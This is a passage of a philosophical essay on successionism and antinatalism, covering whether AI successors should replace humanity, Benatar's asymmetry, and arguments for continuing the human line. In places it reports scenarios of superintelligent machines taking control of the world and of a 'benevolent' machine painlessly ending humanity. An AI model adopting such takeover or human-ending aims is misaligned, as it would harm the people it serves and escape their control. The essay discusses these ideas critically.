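It is also a large step from "children bias their parents" to "having children is unethical". We expect a judge with a personal interest in a case to withdraw from it, but we don't expect judges to avoid acquiring personal interests. A researcher who worried about parental bias could likewise leave certain decisions to colleagues. The argument also assumes that a parent's attachment distorts judgement, when it might instead teach parents something about why human lives matter. Nothing in Lanier's reports suggests that the researchers had an answer to this.

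Lanier gives no names, and neither Torres nor Price quotes anyone who states the belief about children in the first person. All three reports come from Lanier, so they cannot corroborate one another as reports from three witnesses could. They may also overlap, since he could have repeated a remark from one dinner in an essay, an interview and a conversation with a journalist.

His own opinions may affect what he notices. In the *Vox* interview he argues that AI is best understood as a new form of collaboration between people, not a new entity. Someone who believes this is likely to find talk of AI heirs especially absurd and to remember it. This doesn't suggest that he made anything up, but the remarks he remembers may not be typical of the ones he heard.

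Some of the speakers may not have meant what they said. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Qureshi introduces a June 2026 interview with Sun, a writer who studies the AI industry. By Qureshi's summary, "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, and people gain standing by sounding disruptive, for example with slogans about replacing all human labour. Someone who heard "I would never have a bio baby" over dinner and repeated it afterwards would have trouble telling whether the speaker was expressing a sincere moral conviction or trying to sound bold.

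The weaker claim, that some researchers think of machines as their children, is easier to judge because more than one person has reported it. O'Gieblyn, in *Against AI*, recalls meeting many researchers who seemed confused about the line between a product and a child, and says the women among them were, if anything, more prone to this confusion. But thinking of a machine as a child doesn't imply giving up having children, since plenty of people call a company or a novel their baby and also have children.

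### The New York symposium

The fullest first-hand account of successionists in conversation is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel. In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium on the idea of a worthy successor, which Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. The organisers let her in on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy.

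Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He suggested that humanity is carrying it like a torch but might not be the best carrier. If AI could take it much further and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he said, perhaps we should let it. The audience applauded loudly. This argument comes closer to Shiller's premise than Faggella's definition does, because it concerns the quality of experience as well as who holds power.

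Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed, saying that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella, the host, told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. This was a quip, and Faggella had not polled the room, but it suggests that he regards his own position as very unusual outside it.

Samuel then joined a couple of dozen attendees for drinks on a hotel balcony and found that they wanted different futures. Some were transhumanists, who hope to improve humans through technology and keep some version of humanity going. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist was excited about merging humans with AI and expected only a select group of people to make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if humans did not survive at all, because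 he thought the human spirit would in some sense live on in AI systems, which have learned from human text.

Samuel's account confirms Lanier's wider claim that some people inside leading AI companies would accept the end of humanity. She does not corroborate his claim about babies, because she does not report anyone saying that people should stop having children. Her guests had accepted an invitation to an event about worthy successors, so they are a poor guide to what their colleagues think.

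### Extinction neutralism

The company researcher on the balcony said he was okay with humans disappearing, not that he wanted it. Torres calls this indifference extinction neutralism. A neutralist might reason that the humans of ten thousand years from now will be strangers with unfamiliar values, and feel no closer to them than to the machines of the same period.

This is easy to overstate. Price described his subjects as "untroubled" by the thought that AI might push humanity aside. Landymore's article on the same essay calls them "pretty okay with" such an outcome, but its headline is *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

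Torres thinks the difference hardly matters in practice and classes both attitudes as pro-extinctionism. In Truthdig, Torres argues that superintelligent machines will take control of the world for the same reason that humans, and not chimpanzees or gorillas, control it now. The machines will then have little reason to keep a species they regard as inferior, so humans will be marginalized or, more likely, go extinct. Torres concludes that anyone who wants such machines and does not care whether humans survive is helping to bring about human extinction, whatever they say they want.

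The comparison with apes supports only part of this. Humans have treated chimpanzees and gorillas badly, but both still exist, partly because some humans want them to. If the comparison holds, we would lose power and our survival would depend on how the new rulers felt about us, which is alarming but falls short of extinction.

Torres has a better case if we ask what a neutralist would give up to keep humans around. Suppose preserving a human population would take one millionth of the successors' energy. People who want humanity gone would refuse even if it took none. Defenders of the human line would give up that much, and probably a great deal more. Pure neutralists see no difference between the outcomes, so they have no reason to give up anything. Since human survival always takes some resources, their indifference would not protect humanity.

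Few people are likely to be pure neutralists, however. Someone can be indifferent to the survival of *Homo sapiens* and still think it wrong to kill living humans or make them miserable. Such a person would oppose a violent takeover but not a peaceful decline. Uncertainty about machine consciousness also gives neutralists a reason to keep humans as a backup. If there were a one in five chance that the successors felt nothing, a world without humans or other animals would have a one in five chance of containing no experiences worth having. Reserving a millionth of the energy for humans would be a very small sacrifice to guard against that.

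Torres's claim is most convincing about people who are building powerful AI as quickly as they can. If that work is likely to make humans lose control of their future, then not caring whether humans survive is dangerous, even if the neutralist bears them no ill will. Parenthood is different because people have children unless something stops them. Someone indifferent to human survival has no reason to interfere, and could consistently raise a large family. Their indifference to births would contribute to extinction only if births were already too low to sustain the species, since a neutralist would see no need to increase them. Indifference therefore cannot justify the replacement antinatalist view that people should stop having children even where births are plentiful.

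### How common is the view?

Writers on successionism disagree about how widespread it is. Price calls it a niche position with influential believers. Lanier told him that few people think humans should get out of the way, but that those who do "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Samuel says it is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Torres makes the strongest claim, writing in *Digital Eugenics* that replacing our species with autonomous AIs has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley over the past decade.

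Most of these statements are compatible, because a view can be influential without being popular. A few people in the right positions could shape the most advanced systems, which is also why Sun, in Qureshi's summary, thinks the personal beliefs of AI builders matter so much. Only Torres's claim requires many people to hold the view, and the evidence for it is a list of prominent people who want quite different things. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes, and added that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain so that someone can upload it later, which is a plan for his own survival. The AI blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky said that he would ultimately trade all of humanity for superintelligences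 that cared about each other and had fun, but only if the trade were reliable and there were no other way to get them. Torres is right that each of these men can imagine a future without *Homo sapiens* as it now is, but in the remarks Torres quotes, none of them says that anyone should give up having children for it.

No survey appears to have asked AI researchers or the public whether AI should replace humanity, or whether people should stop having children to make room for it. The closest polls measure fear of extinction. Truthdig cites a 2017 poll in which roughly 40% of Americans thought global warming had at least a 50% chance of driving humans extinct, and a later one in which 55% were very or somewhat worried that advanced AI could threaten the existence of the human race. These figures suggest that successionists would have trouble winning an election, but they don't show what people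 think of being replaced by a happy and benevolent AI, which someone who fears a hostile one may never have considered.

Counting childless AI researchers would not help either, because people avoid parenthood for many reasons, and one that circulates in AI circles is nearly the opposite of Shiller's. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* describes people who see no point in having children because they expect artificial superintelligence to kill everyone, whereas a replacement antinatalist would forgo children to make room for AI. A useful survey would have to ask about each of the four claims separately. It would also have to ask people who had decided against children whether AI was part of the reason and, if so, whether they were making room for it or afraid of it.

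## Why classic antinatalists reject successors

Classic antinatalists forgo children for the children's own sake, because they think existence harms whoever comes into it. Many of their reasons apply to a conscious machine as much as to a baby. Benatar writes mainly about human births in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), but he says his argument covers all sentient beings, since all of them can suffer harm. That would include an artificial mind with feelings.

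### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar takes a possible person, X, and compares the outcome in which X exists with the one in which X never does. The comparison, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets out in detail, has four parts:

1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody enjoys that good.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless it deprives somebody.

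| | If X exists | If X never exists | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present (bad) | Absent (good) | Never existing |
| Pleasure | Present (good) | Absent (not bad) | Neither |

The last entry is surprising. Benatar denies that a life with pleasure is better than no life, though one would expect it to be, since a life without pain is better than a life with it. His reason is that X would have to exist to miss the pleasure. Existing therefore has a disadvantage for X and no advantage to offset it. A painkiller is a rough analogy, since it helps someone with migraines but doesn't make them better off than someone who never gets headaches. Most people would reply that friendship and music are more than relief from something worse.

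Benatar defends claims 3 and 4 by arguing that they explain judgements people already make. Most of us think it wrong to create someone who will suffer terribly, but we don't think a couple who could have a happy child must have one. It would be odd to have a child for that child's benefit, but normal to avoid having one because it would suffer. A parent can regret a child's birth for the child's sake, but if a child never existed, nobody can regret for its sake that it was never born. We are sad about suffering in distant places, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

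Other philosophers explain these judgements differently. David DeGrazia suggests that we have much stronger duties not to harm people than to benefit them, and that reproductive freedom explains the rest. Thaddeus Metz proposes that when nobody exists, the absence of pain is merely "not bad" and the absence of pleasure "not good". On this symmetrical view, a happy enough life is better than none. Elizabeth Harman objects that Benatar confuses what makes the world better with what is good for a person. The absence of pain may make the world better, but it cannot be good for someone who never exists. Ben Bradley argues that if pleasure is good, it must be better than its absence, because that is part of what "good" means.

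We don't grieve for the missing inhabitants of the uninhabited island, which supports claim 4. But if claim 3 were true, we should be pleased that nobody there is in pain, and hardly anyone is pleased. Metz's version fits that reaction better, though it needs something like DeGrazia's point about duties to explain why nobody has to have happy children. Benatar has replied to most of his published critics and kept his main conclusions. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he answers a group of critics who met at a conference in Johannesburg.

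### How bad human lives are

Benatar also argues, without relying on the asymmetry, that "even the best lives are very bad" and that people who think otherwise are mistaken about their own lives.

Benatar argues that several habits of mind lead people to overrate their lives. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect the future to go better than it will. Most believe they are better off than average. After a misfortune they adjust their expectations, so their ratings of their own lives rise back towards the old level even if their circumstances don't improve. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they barely notice hardships that everybody shares. Benatar thinks these errors matter whether well-being consists in pleasure, getting what one wants or a list of objective goods. He thinks that if we saw an ordinary life accurately, we clearly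 would not inflict its harms on somebody who already exists. A few children might escape most of those harms, but since parents cannot know which ones, he compares having a child to Russian roulette.

DeGrazia replies that the gladness of so many people is evidence that their lives are good. Harman adds that a loving relationship easily outweighs small harms such as being tired or hungry. Benatar also has to show that people overrate their lives by so much that lives they consider good are actually bad, and evidence of a general bias towards optimism doesn't establish that. If someone rates her life at 8 out of 10 and optimism has added 2 points, her life is a 6, which is worse than she thinks but not very bad.

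Shiller can use this part of Benatar's case because it concerns the bodies and minds that humans happen to have. If it were the only reason not to have children, a classic antinatalist could become a replacement antinatalist once engineers could build beings without our defects. But the asymmetry also counts against creating such beings, because a much better life can still contain some pain.

### A child, a nearly painless machine and a painless one

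This example uses invented amounts of pleasure and pain for three possible beings. A human child would have 60 units of pleasure and 40 of pain. One artificial mind would have 1,000 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, and another would have 1,000 units of pleasure and be unable to suffer.

| | Pleasure minus pain | Does existence harm it, on Benatar's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Human child | +20 | Yes, seriously |
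| Artificial mind that suffers a little | +999 | Yes, slightly |
| Artificial mind that cannot suffer | +1,000 | No |

Shiller would regard all three as better off for existing, as would anyone who weighs pleasure against pain. Benatar doesn't count pleasure as an advantage of existing over never existing, so he would count only the pain, which is 40 units for the child and 1 for the nearly painless machine.

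*Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2024) describes Seana Shiffrin's argument that we may presume consent when we harm people to prevent a greater harm to them, but not when we do it to give them benefits. A surgeon, for example, may cut an unconscious patient to save his life. But creating a new being does not save it from any harm. Together with the asymmetry, this implies that we wrong both the child and the machine that suffers a little by creating them. On the strict reading that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, even the slightest harm makes it impermissible to create someone.

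The painless mind, by contrast, has no pain to count against its existence, though its pleasure still does not count in favour. Campbell Brown, who thinks Benatar's view leads to dubious verdicts, quotes him as saying that a life containing only good is "neither a harm nor a benefit" and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. Classic antinatalists can therefore permit such successors, since building them would do them no wrong, but have no duty to create them, since declining to do so would deprive nobody. Chomanski (2021), in *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, likewise argues that antinatalists can consider it permissible to create some possible conscious machines. He also examines three arguments against making potentially conscious AI and concludes that each one, applied consistently, would make human procreation at best morally problematic.

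Few of the successors that Shiller describes would qualify for this exemption, because he is willing to make them mortal and let them fail in love if that would deepen their lives. Such beings would suffer at least a little. These hardships are meant to answer the complaint that perfect lives would be shallow, but the more of them Shiller allows, the more reason a classic antinatalist has to object.

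The efficiency of artificial beings makes this worse. If harms add up across individuals, eight billion humans with 40 units of pain each suffer 320 billion units, while a trillion machines with only one unit each suffer a trillion. Replacement would then roughly triple the total harm, even though Shiller regards the ability to support more happy beings on the same resources as an advantage. With equal numbers, the machines would be better than another generation of humans on Benatar's view, though an empty world would be better than either.

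Benatar's indifference to painless minds also has an awkward consequence. Suppose two minds cannot suffer, and one has 1,000 units of pleasure while the other has 10. If each is exactly as good as never existing, they seem to be equally good, which is hard to believe. Benatar could say that the comparison with never existing is special and does not carry over to comparisons between lives. But then his asymmetry offers no guidance to an engineer choosing which of the two minds to build.

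### Risk and imposition

Many antinatalists don't rely on the asymmetry. Häyry, a philosopher, and Sukenick, an activist and podcast host, call it "incomprehensible" in their introduction. They also find the argument from the poor quality of all lives "unconvincing", though they accept the conclusion that both arguments support. Their own case begins with the risk of having a child, which they suggest is like handing a stranger a bag that contains either jewels or explosives.

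The usual answer is that careful parents can make disaster very unlikely. Häyry and Sukenick reply that this covers only one generation. The child may have descendants, and eventually one of them will have a truly miserable life. They compare that person to the child in Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a happy city whose citizens keep one child in filth and darkness because their happiness depends on it. They argue that anyone who starts a line of descendants helps to create such a city.

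The arithmetic partly supports Häyry and Sukenick. If one life in a thousand is miserable and each person has two children, a parent will have 8,190 descendants after twelve generations, and the chance that none of them is miserable is well under one in a thousand. But a person born in the twelfth generation also has up to 4,096 ancestors in the original parent's generation. If those ancestors shared the responsibility equally, one parent's share would be a thousandth of a miserable life per generation, and it would take a thousand generations to add up to a whole one. Häyry and Sukenick would not divide the blame like this, because their argument depends mostly on the principle that contributing to severe suffering is wrong even when other people's choices are also needed to bring it about.

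The same reasoning applies to artificial successors, possibly with more force. If a design went wrong in only one of every million copies, a population of ten billion would include ten thousand miserable minds, and the designers could not share the responsibility with thousands of other ancestors. The risk would disappear only if the successors could not suffer at all, and their makers would have to be certain of that.

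Häyry and Sukenick's other objection is that parents bring their children up to want children of their own before they can think about it. Having children gives many people's lives meaning, they argue, but only because of this upbringing. A person who had piano lessons as a child can easily stop playing, but the expectation of parenthood is much harder to shake off, and Häyry and Sukenick think it violates a child's right to an open future. Parents who warn their children against procreation also impose something on them. The book quotes Danny Shine, a father who tells his children that he does not want to be a grandfather and admits that this is tough for them.

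Engineers who designed a mind to be benevolent and glad of its existence would shape it more thoroughly than any parent could. Häyry and Sukenick base their complaint on a need to make one's own choices, so it might not apply to a mind that lacked this need. Julio Cabrera, another antinatalist they discuss, would have less reason to exempt such a mind. He draws on Kant's principle that we must never treat humanity merely as a means, and argues that parents do so by having children whose lives they inevitably manipulate and control. If the principle extends to artificial persons, his objection covers even minds that never suffer. It would be especially hard to answer for anyone who wanted to build such minds because they turn energy into well-being so efficiently.

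### Suffering and the biosphere

Negative utilitarians think that we should minimise suffering, and the strictest of them hold that no amount of happiness can make up for it. They add up everyone's suffering, whereas Benatar starts from the harm to whoever is created. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian would have to favour exterminating the human race. BLTC Research's *Negative Utilitarianism* concedes that the theory favours a painless end to the world over continued misery, but replies that nobody could plan or carry this out painlessly. This defence is weak because the distress caused might be small compared with all the suffering of the future. Many philosophers also see the theory's support for ending the world as a reason to reject it.

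Happy successors have no value in themselves for a strict negative utilitarian, since an empty planet contains just as little suffering, but they could still be useful. David Pearce, a negative utilitarian who is childless and recommends childlessness to others, doubts that humanity will ever choose to die out. He puts his hope in gene editing, which he thinks could make our descendants invulnerable to suffering. A negative utilitarian who agreed with him on both points would have reason to prefer such posthumans to humans as they are. Häyry and Sukenick consider the plan unrealistic and object that it lets people go on having children in the meantime.

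The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which dates from 1991, makes the type of argument against having children that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls misanthropic. Such arguments rest on the harm that new people would do to other people, animals and the environment, rather than on the child's own suffering. Patricia MacCormack, a philosopher whom Häyry and Sukenick discuss at length, similarly wants humanity to fade away so that other species can flourish, whereas Shiller asks humans to make room for machines.

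Someone with these priorities would judge artificial successors by what they did to the planet. A machine civilisation that covered the land in solar panels and server halls would be no improvement on humanity, but an environmental antinatalist would have no obvious reason to object to one that lived on the Moon, where it would not damage the biosphere.

### What antinatalists have said about machine sentience

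In *The Philosophy To End All Philosophy*, a summary of their book on the Blog of the APA, Häyry and Sukenick report that some antinatalists oppose developing machine sentience. They describe the best possible world as one that has broken the cycle of sentience, "organic or otherwise".

The book calls this position "artificial-intelligence antinatalism". It starts from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's worry that thinking machines would probably become able to suffer. Mass production could then create billions of suffering individuals, and if the machines learned to make more of themselves, this would closely resemble birth. Häyry and Sukenick say their intuitions about artificial life differ slightly, but both reject the idea that people could escape extinction by uploading their minds to a computer. They suspect that uploading would kill the original person and create somebody new who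 might suffer, which would make it another way of procreating.

Metzinger also imagines a superintelligent and compassionate machine that decides humans are too attached to existence to end their own suffering, and so painlessly ends humanity. Häyry and Sukenick list a "benevolent machine" among thirteen ways humanity might stop reproducing once it had resolved to, and say they would welcome such a machine. In both scenarios, AI would help bring about human extinction without inheriting the future.

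The two sides would also react differently to the future of unfeeling "zombies" that Shiller dreads. To someone concerned only with suffering, that future is as good as an empty planet and better than a happy but imperfect civilisation. Häyry and Sukenick warn, however, that if plants and bacteria were left behind, they could again evolve into creatures that suffer. Unconscious machines clever enough to build conscious ones would pose the same danger, probably much sooner.

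### Antinatalism without pro-mortalism

In 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it "an intentional act of terrorism" driven by antinatalist beliefs. Torres argues in Truthdig that the bomber was more precisely an efilist, one of perhaps a few hundred people who combine antinatalism with pro-mortalism and so see death as a justified way to prevent suffering.

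Benatar separates the two views by arguing that no life is worth starting, but that many are worth continuing. The asymmetry allows this because Claim 4 applies only when the absence of pleasure deprives nobody, and death does deprive somebody. *Should anti-natalists strive to improve the world?* (Lougheed, 2026) even argues that an antinatalist can reasonably hope for much longer lives, or for immortality.

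Some critics think the distinction fails. In *Better No Longer to Be*, McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue that anyone who accepts both of Benatar's arguments must also accept pro-mortalism. Their objection is stronger against his claim about the quality of life than against the asymmetry, because if even the best lives are very bad, it is hard to see why they should be worth continuing. Benatar can answer that death is a further harm, and a co-author of the Blog of the APA post, replying to a reader, describes him as assigning a negative value to both life and death. In any case, a judgement about how well someone's life is going would not give anyone else permission to end it.

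A classic antinatalist who thinks it wrong to create a conscious AI need not want to switch off one that already exists, since it might have an interest in continuing to exist. And if death is a harm, creating a mind that felt no pain but would eventually die might still be harmful.

### The two views compared

Taking Benatar as the representative of the classic view and Shiller as that of the replacement view, the disagreement looks like this:

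| | Classic antinatalism | Replacement antinatalism |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for not having children | Existence would harm the child | The child would use resources on which others could live better |
| Whose interests count | Those of beings who exist or will exist; nobody loses by never existing | Those of future generations, even when our choice changes who they are |
| Attitude to successors | Opposed to any that would suffer harm, indifferent to the rest | In favour, once they could have much better lives than ours |
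| Preferred end state | No sentient life, or none that suffers harm | Flourishing successors and few or no humans |
| What would change its defenders' minds | Good reasons to think that missing pleasure counts against never existing and that most lives are good | Good reasons to think that better successors are impossible, or that humans have a value nothing else can supply |

Benatar has two separate arguments against having children, and both would have to fail before a classic antinatalist could accept parenthood. The first is that human lives are too bad to start. The second is the asymmetry, which implies that it is wrong to start any life with some pain in it, even if human lives are better than he thinks.

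### Should humanity continue until better minds exist?

Classic antinatalists also want people to stop having children now, whereas replacement antinatalists need some births to continue, because somebody has to build the successors.

Gould (2021), in *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, uses this difference against the classic view. Gould takes up the proposal that humanity should "hand over the keys" to artificial beings and go extinct gracefully, and suggests that we may be obliged not to die out until those beings have emerged. The asymmetry argument, Gould says, is about minds like ours, and future minds could be different in ways that matter. Reconstructed in steps, the challenge runs:

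1. It may be possible to create minds that coming into existence would not harm.
2. The existence of these minds would be very good.
3. They will exist only if humans go on having children for some time.
4. The good of their existence could outweigh the harm to those children.
5. So people may have children until such minds exist, and perhaps they must.

Lougheed (2023), in *Future minds are not a challenge to anti-natalism*, replies that this misunderstands Benatar. The asymmetry argument makes it unjustified to create a person who will experience any harm at all, whatever the benefits of existing. A child born today will suffer harm, so creating that child is unjustified even if the child might grow up to help build minds that won't. Lougheed also considers two readings of Gould that allow weighing harms against benefits, and argues that they fail as well.

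Lougheed is right about Benatar, although the asymmetry alone does not rule out every trade-off between people. The asymmetry concerns what is better or worse for whoever is created, and we need a further moral principle to explain why we may not harm one person to help others. Benatar himself discusses a problem of competing interests, the hardships that the last generations would face if births dwindled.

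But Gould's challenge fails even if trade-offs are allowed, because the mistake is in step 2, before any weighing begins. Suppose that humanity needs another ten billion births before it can build a trillion painless minds. With the invented figures above, the births involve 400 billion units of pain, and the painless minds would have a quadrillion units of pleasure between them. Anyone who adds up pleasure and pain would favor the births. For Benatar, that pleasure is no reason to create the minds, since nobody would miss it if they never existed. He therefore counts 400 billion units of pain against the plan and nothing in its favor.

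Gould does have a point about how antinatalists state their view. Benatar writes that coming into existence is "always a serious harm", but a painless artificial mind would be a counterexample. A more careful version would cover only beings that will suffer some harm. This revision would change little in Benatar's position, since he accepts that a life containing only good would not be a harm, and his advice to prospective parents would stay the same.

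The challenge is harder for negative utilitarians. If future minds could end a great deal of suffering, for instance among wild animals, then a few more generations of humans might be justified. Häyry and Sukenick raise the same puzzle half-jokingly about aliens. They ask whether someone who opposed extraterrestrial procreation should want humans to keep reproducing until aliens arrive and someone can talk them out of procreating. The answer would depend on how much suffering is involved, which nobody knows.

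People who reject the asymmetry and think happy lives are worth creating can also accept Gould's argument. It would give them a reason to have children now, but only as a means to something else, and only until the successors could manage without us.

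## The case for continuing the human line

Defenders of the human line think people should keep having children even after AI successors could manage without humans. Shiller's version of replacement is hard for them to answer because it is voluntary and comfortable. To call it a bad outcome, they have to identify something that the world would lose and the successors could not supply.

### What successors could replace

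Torres sorts views about human extinction by how they judge Being Extinct, the condition that follows once the process of Going Extinct is over:

- Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out.
- Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct is bad as well, because of what the world would then lack.
- Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

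Parfit's best-known example illustrates the difference with three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With a population of eight billion, the second war kills 80 million more people than the first. An equivalence theorist thinks the second war is worse only because of those extra deaths. Parfit, a further-loss theorist, thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all later generations from existing. A pro-extinctionist would usually condemn both wars but think that things improved once the last person had died.

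On an equivalence view, a peaceful and voluntary replacement would not be bad. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong and accepts two of them, the pain or death of existing people and their psychological trauma. She rejects the other two, the loss of civilisation and the millions of people who would never be born.

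Replacement antinatalists belong to two of Torres's groups at once. They are pro-extinctionists about *Homo sapiens* but further-loss theorists about final extinction.

So the case for the human line has to rest on a further-loss view that still applies when successors exist. Successors could make up for most of the losses that philosophers list. One of the stranger losses comes from Günther Anders, who wrote during the Cold War that extinction would make the dead die a second time, because nobody would be left to remember them.

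| What final extinction would cost | Could successors supply it? |
|---|---|
| The happiness of later generations | Yes, if they are conscious and their lives go well |
| Progress on unfinished projects, such as a complete theory of the universe | Yes, if they take them up |
| Moral agents, in a universe that may have no others | Yes, if they act for moral reasons |
| Someone to remember the dead | Yes, if they keep our records and care about them |
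| Human beings | No |

Defending humanity by pointing to the good things in human life can backfire. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, discuss the philosopher Richard Kraut's presumption that we should perpetuate humanity indefinitely because of the great benefits that would follow. His critic Murphy replied that this reasoning could also justify extinction, since beings further from human nature might enjoy greater benefits. The last row of the table therefore needs its own defence. Successors are by definition not human, but defenders of the human line have to explain why that matters if successors can supply everything else.

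### Favouring our own kind

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defends giving humans special consideration without claiming that we matter to the universe. He thinks that humans matter to humans, and that "she is a human being" can by itself be a reason to help someone, whatever her intelligence or capacity for joy. He imagines benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never go well until we are gone. Williams would ask a human who supported them which side he was on. Shiller's proposal is a gentler version of the aliens' case, with artificial beings in their place and a human making the argument.

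Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, says she opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and would not sterilise or kill them so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She doesn't expect others to put her family first, but she expects most people to agree that they may each put their own family first, and to want humanity to continue.

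Page called this sort of preference speciesist in his dispute with Musk, and Shiller compares it to favouring one's own sex or race. Savulescu and Peter Singer make the same comparison in arguing against Williams. Grau (2016) defends Williams against them in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and reports that Savulescu also considers species membership arbitrary; like membership of a race, it is unearned.

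Panickssery cannot answer the charge just by saying that humans are her own kind, since a racist can say the same about white people. But racists do more than hope their group will continue. They treat other people as less worthy, usually because of false beliefs about them, and take things from them. Suppose a people of five thousand want their families and language to survive. We would not call them racists for having children instead of making room for a happier people next door, though they would be racists if they thought their neighbours' suffering mattered less.

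This suggests that partiality towards humans is easiest to defend before successors exist, because a decision not to build them takes nothing from anyone. Shiller could reply that the non-identity problem seems to show that some choices are wrong even though they harm no one. But few people think a couple acts wrongly by having a healthy child when another couple's child would have been happier. Once conscious machines exist, humans who denied them the energy they needed to live just because they were machines would be much closer to racists. Partiality would then support sharing the world with them, and perhaps keeping more of it for ourselves than an impartial judge would allow.

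Williams also suspects his opponents of judging humanity from a point of view outside it, which no human can occupy. This is less convincing. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, points out that people can deny that humans are more important without taking a cosmic point of view, just as Williams can affirm it without taking one. Humans who side with other animals do so from a human point of view. Shiller also argues from a human point of view, as someone who values love, novels and mathematics and wants there to be more lives that contain them.

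Panickssery describes her preference as hardwired, and readers of her essay objected that hostility towards rivals is hardwired too. They are right that instinct alone doesn't justify a preference. People must also endorse it on reflection, and most parents who reflect on their special concern for their children still do. It is less obvious that people would endorse a special concern for their whole species, because nobody knows eight billion people the way a parent knows a child.

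The problem gets worse further into the future. An extinction neutralist feels no closer to the humans living then than to machines. At thirty years per generation, people living ten thousand years from now would be more than 330 generations removed from us. They may find our deepest convictions as strange as we find human sacrifice.

Panickssery would answer that each step matters as well as the outcome. She could accept very gradual change in which each generation grows out of the one before and approves of the one after, and she says she values her children apart from any grandchildren they might have. Nobody has to love a stranger 330 generations away, because at every step parents love their own children. Panickssery contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take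 over the planet.

This kind of continuity doesn't obviously require biology, though. Adoptive parents love children who aren't biologically related to them. If the last human parents brought up artificial children, loved them and approved of how they turned out, the continuity would survive even though the species had ended. Panickssery's objection is much stronger against engineers who design a superior population in a laboratory and ask everyone else to make way for it. Its strength against the generational replacement Shiller describes, in which people's own children are artificial, depends on whether parents could come to feel about such children as they do about human ones.

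Partial reasons also vary with the people who have them. The philosopher Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging our species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons may favour survival for a while but will probably eventually favour extinction, leaving our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. If he is right, a generation that had lost interest in continuing would have lost most of its reason to do so. If it is legitimate for humans to favour their own kind, it is also legitimate for artificial beings to favour theirs. Partiality therefore gives humans a reason not to create powerful rivals, since it would not give those rivals a reason to spare us.

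### Keeping what already exists

A second argument would apply even to someone with no attachment to humanity. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Someone with this bias would save an old cathedral in a country she will never visit, even if a finer building could take its place. Similarly, an alien who came across humanity could have a reason to preserve it, though not one based on partiality.

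According to a review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen identifies three sources of the bias. The first is personal value, which a thing has because of its relationship to particular people. The second is particular value, which a thing has as the particular valuable thing it is. The third is the idea that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything. An argument from personal value is again an argument from partiality, and accepting the given, if applied widely, might rule out a good deal of medicine. Particular value, on which Cohen concentrates, is the best candidate for a separate argument against replacement.

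The argument for preserving existing valuable things is harder to apply to humanity than to a cathedral, because every human now alive will die. Preserving humanity means creating new people, who do not yet exist. Finneron-Burns raises this difficulty for Johann Frick, whose *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Frick holds that we can cherish and protect something valuable in this way without wanting more instances of it. This lets him explain why humanity should last a long time without implying that the population should be as large as possible. But if the valuable things are individual humans, people could respect their value and have no more children. Finneron-Burns reports that Frick does not intend this conclusion.

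She suggests that the existing valuable thing he needs could be humanity as a living whole, which began long before us and continues through children. On this reading, humanity is more like a forest than like the Great Sphinx of Giza. Someone who values the Sphinx only has to look after it, but someone who values a forest has to see that new trees grow, because the old ones die.

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts philosophers who want to conserve humanity with those who want more flourishing lives. He observes that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity survives. That future seems to differ from extinction in that others will live on after them. People who only want more flourishing lives can accept AI successors in that role, but for those who want to conserve humanity, it matters that the survivors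 belong to the same human line.

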